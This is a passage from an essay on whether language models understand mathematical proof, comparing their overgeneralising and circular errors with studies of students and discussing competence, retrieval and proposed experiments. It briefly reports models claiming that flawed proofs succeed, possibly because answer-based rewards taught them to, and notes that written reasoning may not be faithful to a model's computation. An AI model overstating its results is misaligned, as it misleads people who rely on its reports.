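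But part of their case is that a model picks words from a probability distribution learned from text, and we can't infer from this what computation produced the probabilities. In one of their own examples, Jones tosses a coin every morning and wears a suit only if it lands heads. His clothes look random to anyone who can't see the coin, although he follows a strict rule. Similarly, a model that gave high probability only to valid steps would still be predicting the next token.

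Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, ask more precisely whether a model keeps track of the state of a proof or only imitates the writing of people who do. The state consists of the goals still to prove and the assumptions available for each. Both errors could come from losing track of it. A solver who assumes n = 24k and then generalises to all common multiples of 4 and 6 has lost track of an assumption, and one who uses the goal as a premise has lost track of what is still unproved.

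Proof assistants such as Lean keep a list of the current assumptions and update it after every step. A language model has no separate list, so any record of them must be in its hidden states and the text so far. Whether that is enough to keep track of a proof is one of the main questions in *Thinking Machines*. But a model that loses track may still understand the logical principle involved. People forget assumptions too, and often see the mistake as soon as someone points it out.

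### People who accept examples as proof

Martin and Harel's *Proof Frames of Preservice Elementary Teachers* (1989) tested 101 trainee primary-school teachers who were taking a university mathematics course that emphasised proof. They judged arguments for a familiar statement or an unfamiliar one. The familiar statement, which the course had proved, was that a whole number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The unfamiliar one was that if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c.

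For each statement, more than half of the trainees accepted an argument from examples as a mathematical proof. More than 60% accepted a correct general argument, and over a third accepted both kinds. An incorrect general argument convinced 38% of them for the familiar statement and 52% for the unfamiliar one.

Harel and Sowder's *Toward Comprehensive Perspectives on the Learning and Teaching of Proof* reviews many studies with similar results. One student, asked to prove that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, calculated that log(4 × 3 × 7) and log 4 + log 3 + log 7 are both 1.924, did the same for 4, 3 and 6, and concluded that the rule always holds because "these work". In earlier research with 169 mathematics and engineering students, Harel and Sowder sorted what convinces students into three groups: authority or the look of an argument, examples or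 pictures, and deduction.

The table gives results from their review and from Stylianides, Stylianides and Weber, in *Research on the teaching and learning of proof*.

| Participants | What they did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 American pupils in grades 6 to 8 | Used examples to justify general statements | 70% |
| About 400 British pupils aged 11 to 16 | Fully endorsed a generalisation because of examples | Over 40% of responses |
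| 153 British students in their last year of school mathematics | Accepted 16 examples as establishing a statement | About 20% |
| Spanish students starting university | Argued from examples when asked for a proof | About 40% |
| 34 American trainee teachers | Were certain of a general claim because of a carefully chosen test case | 41% |

In the last of these studies, only 62% of the trainee teachers thought that a valid proof established the claim with certainty.

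These results show that people overgeneralise too, but they don't refute the argument from error. Its defenders can reply that these students didn't understand proof either. To refute the argument, we need examples of people who understand the principle and still violate it.

A study by Annie and John Selden comes closer to this. They gave eight mathematics students four arguments for the claim that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Only one was valid. At first, 46% of the students' judgments were correct, about what guessing would produce. By the end of the interview, 81% were. Harel and Sowder report that the Seldens credited the improvement to experience and reflection during the interview. If so, the students already knew much of what they needed but hadn't used it at first. The study had only eight students and no later test, so this is suggestive at best.

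Stylianides and colleagues give other reasons not to read a student's beliefs directly from a bad proof. Some students may know that their argument falls short but be unable to find a better one. Others who say that examples convinced them may mean only that the claim is probably true, which is a reasonable conclusion. Students may also judge the same argument differently depending on whether they ask what convinces them or what would satisfy a teacher. The same problem arises with a model that learned to produce solutions for a grader.

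### How people judge circular arguments

People prefer strong arguments to circular ones from an early age. In *Early sensitivity to arguments*, children aged 3, 4 and 5 and a group of adults chose between two speakers' contradictory opinions, one backed by a strong argument and the other by a circular one. All the age groups preferred the opinion backed by the strong argument.

Adults don't always judge circularity by the right features, though. In experiments with informal arguments, their judgments of whether an argument was circular depended heavily on whether it repeated a claim and where in the line of support the repetition came. They depended very little on whether agreed information supported the claim. When people judged whether the argument was reasonable, they did consider such support, but paid less attention to the claim's position.

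Someone who identifies circular reasoning by looking for repetition may wrongly reject an argument that only returns to an earlier point. They may also miss a circular proof that restates its goal in different words, such as one that assumes "every number has a prime above it" to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

Stylianides and colleagues report that mathematics students also often accept proofs that start from the conclusion. For the claim about n², such a proof might read: "Let n = 3k. Then n² = 9k², which is divisible by 3." Each step is valid, but the proof assumes that n is divisible by 3 and derives that n² is, when it should do the reverse. The Seldens suggest that students accept such proofs because they check the individual calculations and not the overall structure. Gonzalez and colleagues give nearly the same explanation for model judges' mistakes.

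### Whether solvers know that they have failed

Defenders of the argument from error can point out that people and models behave differently when they fail. Petrov and colleagues observed in their study of the USAMO that contestants can usually tell whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models consistently claimed that they had. A contestant who writes down a weak argument in the hope of a few marks knows that it is weak, but a model that presents the same argument as a complete proof may not understand what a proof requires.

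This is a serious reply, but it compares models with unusually capable people. Olympiad contestants have had years of practice and passed several rounds of selection. Many of the trainee teachers believed that examples proved the general statement, so they would not have felt that they had failed after writing such a proof. Petrov and colleagues also based their remark about contestants on an impression rather than a measurement.

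A model's claim that its flawed proof succeeds is also weak evidence that it can't recognise the flaw, because rewards for final answers may have taught it to claim success anyway. Researchers can test this by asking the model about the proof separately. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked nine leading models about single invalid steps, all nine rejected every step.

Still, a person who could reject a step would usually withdraw a proof that depended on it, and models have often failed to do this. Models and skilled people do seem to differ here, but the difference may be in how they check their own work rather than in how well they grasp the rules of logic.

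### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is using it correctly on a given occasion. English speakers, for example, know how to put one clause inside another, yet most get lost in "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" because the sentence overloads their memory.

Similarly, Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that leading models often have surprisingly good strategies for proofs even when they carry out the individual steps unreliably. They can separate the plan from the steps because their checking program tolerates small departures from the required notation and identifies the first substantial error.

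The error rates suggest that GPT-5.2 has some grasp of the rules of logic. It made a logical error in about 0.9% of its lines. If the errors were independent, about 60% of its 100-line proofs would contain at least one. But a model with no grasp of the rules would be unlikely to get more than 99% of its lines right in a proof language that allows many invalid steps.

ProofGrid also makes retrieval less useful, because its problems use symbols without meaning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou borrow a distinction from psychology between crystallised intelligence, which draws on acquired knowledge, and fluid intelligence, which people use on new problems. The table compares three models' scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with their scores on a ProofGrid task that involves writing simple propositional proofs.

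| Model | MATH-500 | Propositional proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

Approximate retrieval could explain why GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek did so much worse on the abstract proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini is an even clearer case, scoring 99.5% on the 2025 AIME but only 6% on a harder ProofGrid task, where o3 scored 22%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well on the abstract proofs as on the competition problems, so its success can't depend mainly on familiar subject matter. It might still rely on familiar forms of proof, which stay the same whatever the symbols stand for.

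This last possibility also weakens the evidence from isolated steps. Inferring A from "if A, then B" and B is one of the best-known fallacies, so a model might reject it because it resembles many textbook examples. Knowing which forms of argument are bad is part of knowing logic, but it falls short of having a general principle.

The distinction between competence and performance can also be used to excuse any error. If every correct step counts as evidence of competence and every mistake as a lapse in performance, no result could count against the model. The claim that the model is competent is only testable if its supporters say in advance when the errors should disappear. For instance, they might predict that the model will stop making a certain error when a program keeps track of its assumptions, or when the model can check one step at a time.

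### The argument from success

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues from what models have achieved. Quanta Magazine asked him whether the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture had involved anything beyond the model's own chain of thought, such as verification in Lean. He replied that the model reasons "like a human would" and that humans don't use Lean when they reason. He also thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to explain away their successes.

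The reasoning behind this view mirrors the argument from error:

- Language models have proved important new theorems.
- Nobody could do that without understanding the principles of proof.
- So language models understand the principles of proof.

The achievements are real, so the question is again which tasks require understanding. Kambhampati doesn't deny the achievements and calls these "wondrous times", but he and Melanie Mitchell both point out that ordinary software often guides a model and checks its output. A model that retrieves plausible steps might therefore succeed because the software removes the bad ones.

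A checker can let a model find a long proof even by guessing. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model chooses each at random from ten options, only one of which is right. Its chance of getting the whole proof right in one attempt is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so checking only complete proofs would be hopeless. But if a checker rejected each wrong step immediately, the model would need about ten tries per step, or about 1,000 in all.

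In practice, no checker does quite this much. Lean rejects invalid steps but accepts valid ones that lead nowhere. In Yu Tsumura's problem, for example, a solver can derive any number of true equations without getting closer to the proof. A model that finds a hard proof with Lean's help must therefore have some way of choosing useful steps, whether we call it retrieval or strategy. If Bubeck's model worked without a checker, it must also have produced mostly valid steps, though checks during its training may have taught it to do so.

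Success may still come from a method quite unlike human understanding. In the 1990s, many people found it hard to imagine that a computer could beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by brute-force search. Mitchell also mentions Google's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes using complex statistical associations that nobody can describe. Success at a task that people solve by understanding therefore doesn't establish understanding, though mathematical models may not work like either of these systems.

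In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg argue that even a model with an arbitrarily low error rate might not share mathematicians' concepts. Any finite set of successes fits more than one concept, just as the first five cases of the circle problem fit both the doubling rule and the true formula. For example, a model might have a slightly different concept of continuity that agrees with ours in every case anyone has tried.

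The philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, raised much the same doubt about people. Tanswell and Berg think the technology behind language models gives us particular reason to worry about it, but we can't conclude from the doubt alone that people understand and models don't.

Tanswell and Berg also distinguish between reliability and mathematical justification. We can use the Miller–Rabin test to identify a large number as prime with as small a chance of error as we like, but mathematicians don't regard the result as a proof. Tanswell and Berg argue that human or computer checking can't turn a model's proofs into proper mathematical justification either. That seems too strong for a proof in Lean if people have compared its formal statement with the original problem. Such a proof doesn't depend on the model's concepts, so it can't be used to determine whether the model understood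 the theorem.

### One word for several abilities

Mitchell's comments on AI reasoning suggest a third position, that solving a problem and describing how one solved it may be separate abilities. She told Quanta Magazine that the written reasoning improves models' results, but that it isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside them and much of it isn't even useful. These claims would seem odd together if reasoning were a single thing that a model either does or doesn't do.

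Mitchell also pointed to *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", names that credit part of a program with the ability its author hopes it has. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question". He advised calling it something like "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

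The fault McDermott describes is circular reasoning, in which a researcher chooses a name that presupposes what they should be showing. "Reasoning model" and "chain of thought" carry the same risk. So does "approximate retrieval", since nobody has specified what a model retrieves when it writes a proof that was in no earlier text. Following McDermott's advice, we would ask separately whether a model can apply universal generalisation, explain it and spot violations, and whether it has a mechanism that implements the rule, instead of asking whether it understands it.

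Lewis Carroll's story "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows that accepting a rule is different from acting on it. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he doesn't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if those two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this as a third premise and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs another premise that links all three to the conclusion, and so on without end.

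The story is usually taken to show that adding a rule of inference as another premise isn't enough, because the reasoner still has to draw the conclusion. Telling a model not to generalise from examples likewise adds a sentence to the text it is given. The model may still generalise from three cases after repeating the rule, explaining it and agreeing with it.

Something similar can happen with people. In an Israeli study that Harel and Sowder describe, 35% of high-school students seemed to regard a general proof as a method for checking each later case. They accepted that the proof was correct, but not that it made checking those cases unnecessary.

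Lean's kernel, by contrast, never breaks the condition on universal generalisation, but it can't explain the rule or say why anyone should accept it. It therefore understands the rule only if correct use is enough for understanding, and by that standard it understands the rule better than any mathematician.

The drawback of splitting understanding into separate abilities, as this third view does, is that we have to test each one and can no longer predict one from another. The word "understand" is useful because the abilities it covers often go together in people. A teacher who hears a student explain a proof well can expect the student to apply the same method to a similar problem. Whether we need to test each ability separately in models depends on how closely their abilities go together, which researchers can measure.

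Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. This is a clear standard for practical use, but it doesn't show why a model fails or where it will fail next.

### Observations that would tell the views apart

The three views are that models mainly retrieve, that they have logical competence but use it unreliably, and that "understanding" covers several abilities, some of which a model can have without the others. All three are consistent with both impressive proofs and elementary errors, so more examples of either won't show which is right, though some experiments might.

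One test would disguise the familiar fallacy of inferring A from "if A, then B" and B. It would replace "if A, then B" with A ★ B, defined as false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise. Logicians define "if A, then B" the same way, so the inference would still be invalid. If models reject the usual version because they recognise its form, they should accept the disguised one more often. If they work out which combinations of true and false are possible, the new symbol should make little difference. Some models might instead judge the disguised inference correctly but be unable to explain why it fails, which would favour the view that judging and explaining are separate abilities. Researchers would also need to include valid inferences with ★ to see how much harder the unfamiliar symbol alone makes the task.

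Another experiment would have a model attempt the same problems many times. Suppose it overgeneralises in 20% of attempts. If these are random lapses, they should be spread over most of the problems. If certain problems lead the model to recall misleading solutions from its training data, it might overgeneralise almost every time on a fifth of the problems and hardly ever on the rest. The problems would need to be equally difficult, because lapses also become more common on harder ones.

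Researchers could also ask a model separately about each overgeneralised step in its proofs, then have it rewrite the proof. A model with the competence should reject the step and either avoid it in the new version or admit that it has no proof. A model that mainly retrieves should miss the error when the step has an unfamiliar form. If recognising and avoiding an error are separate abilities, the model may reject the step and then make the same kind of error in the new version.

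A training experiment could test all three views. Researchers would train a model solely to spot overgeneralised and circular steps in other people's proofs, then count the errors in the proofs it writes on different topics. If both tasks depend on one competence, its proofs should improve as its checking does. If checking and writing are separate abilities, it could become an excellent checker and still make the same mistakes. If it mainly retrieves, its proofs should improve only where they resemble the training examples.
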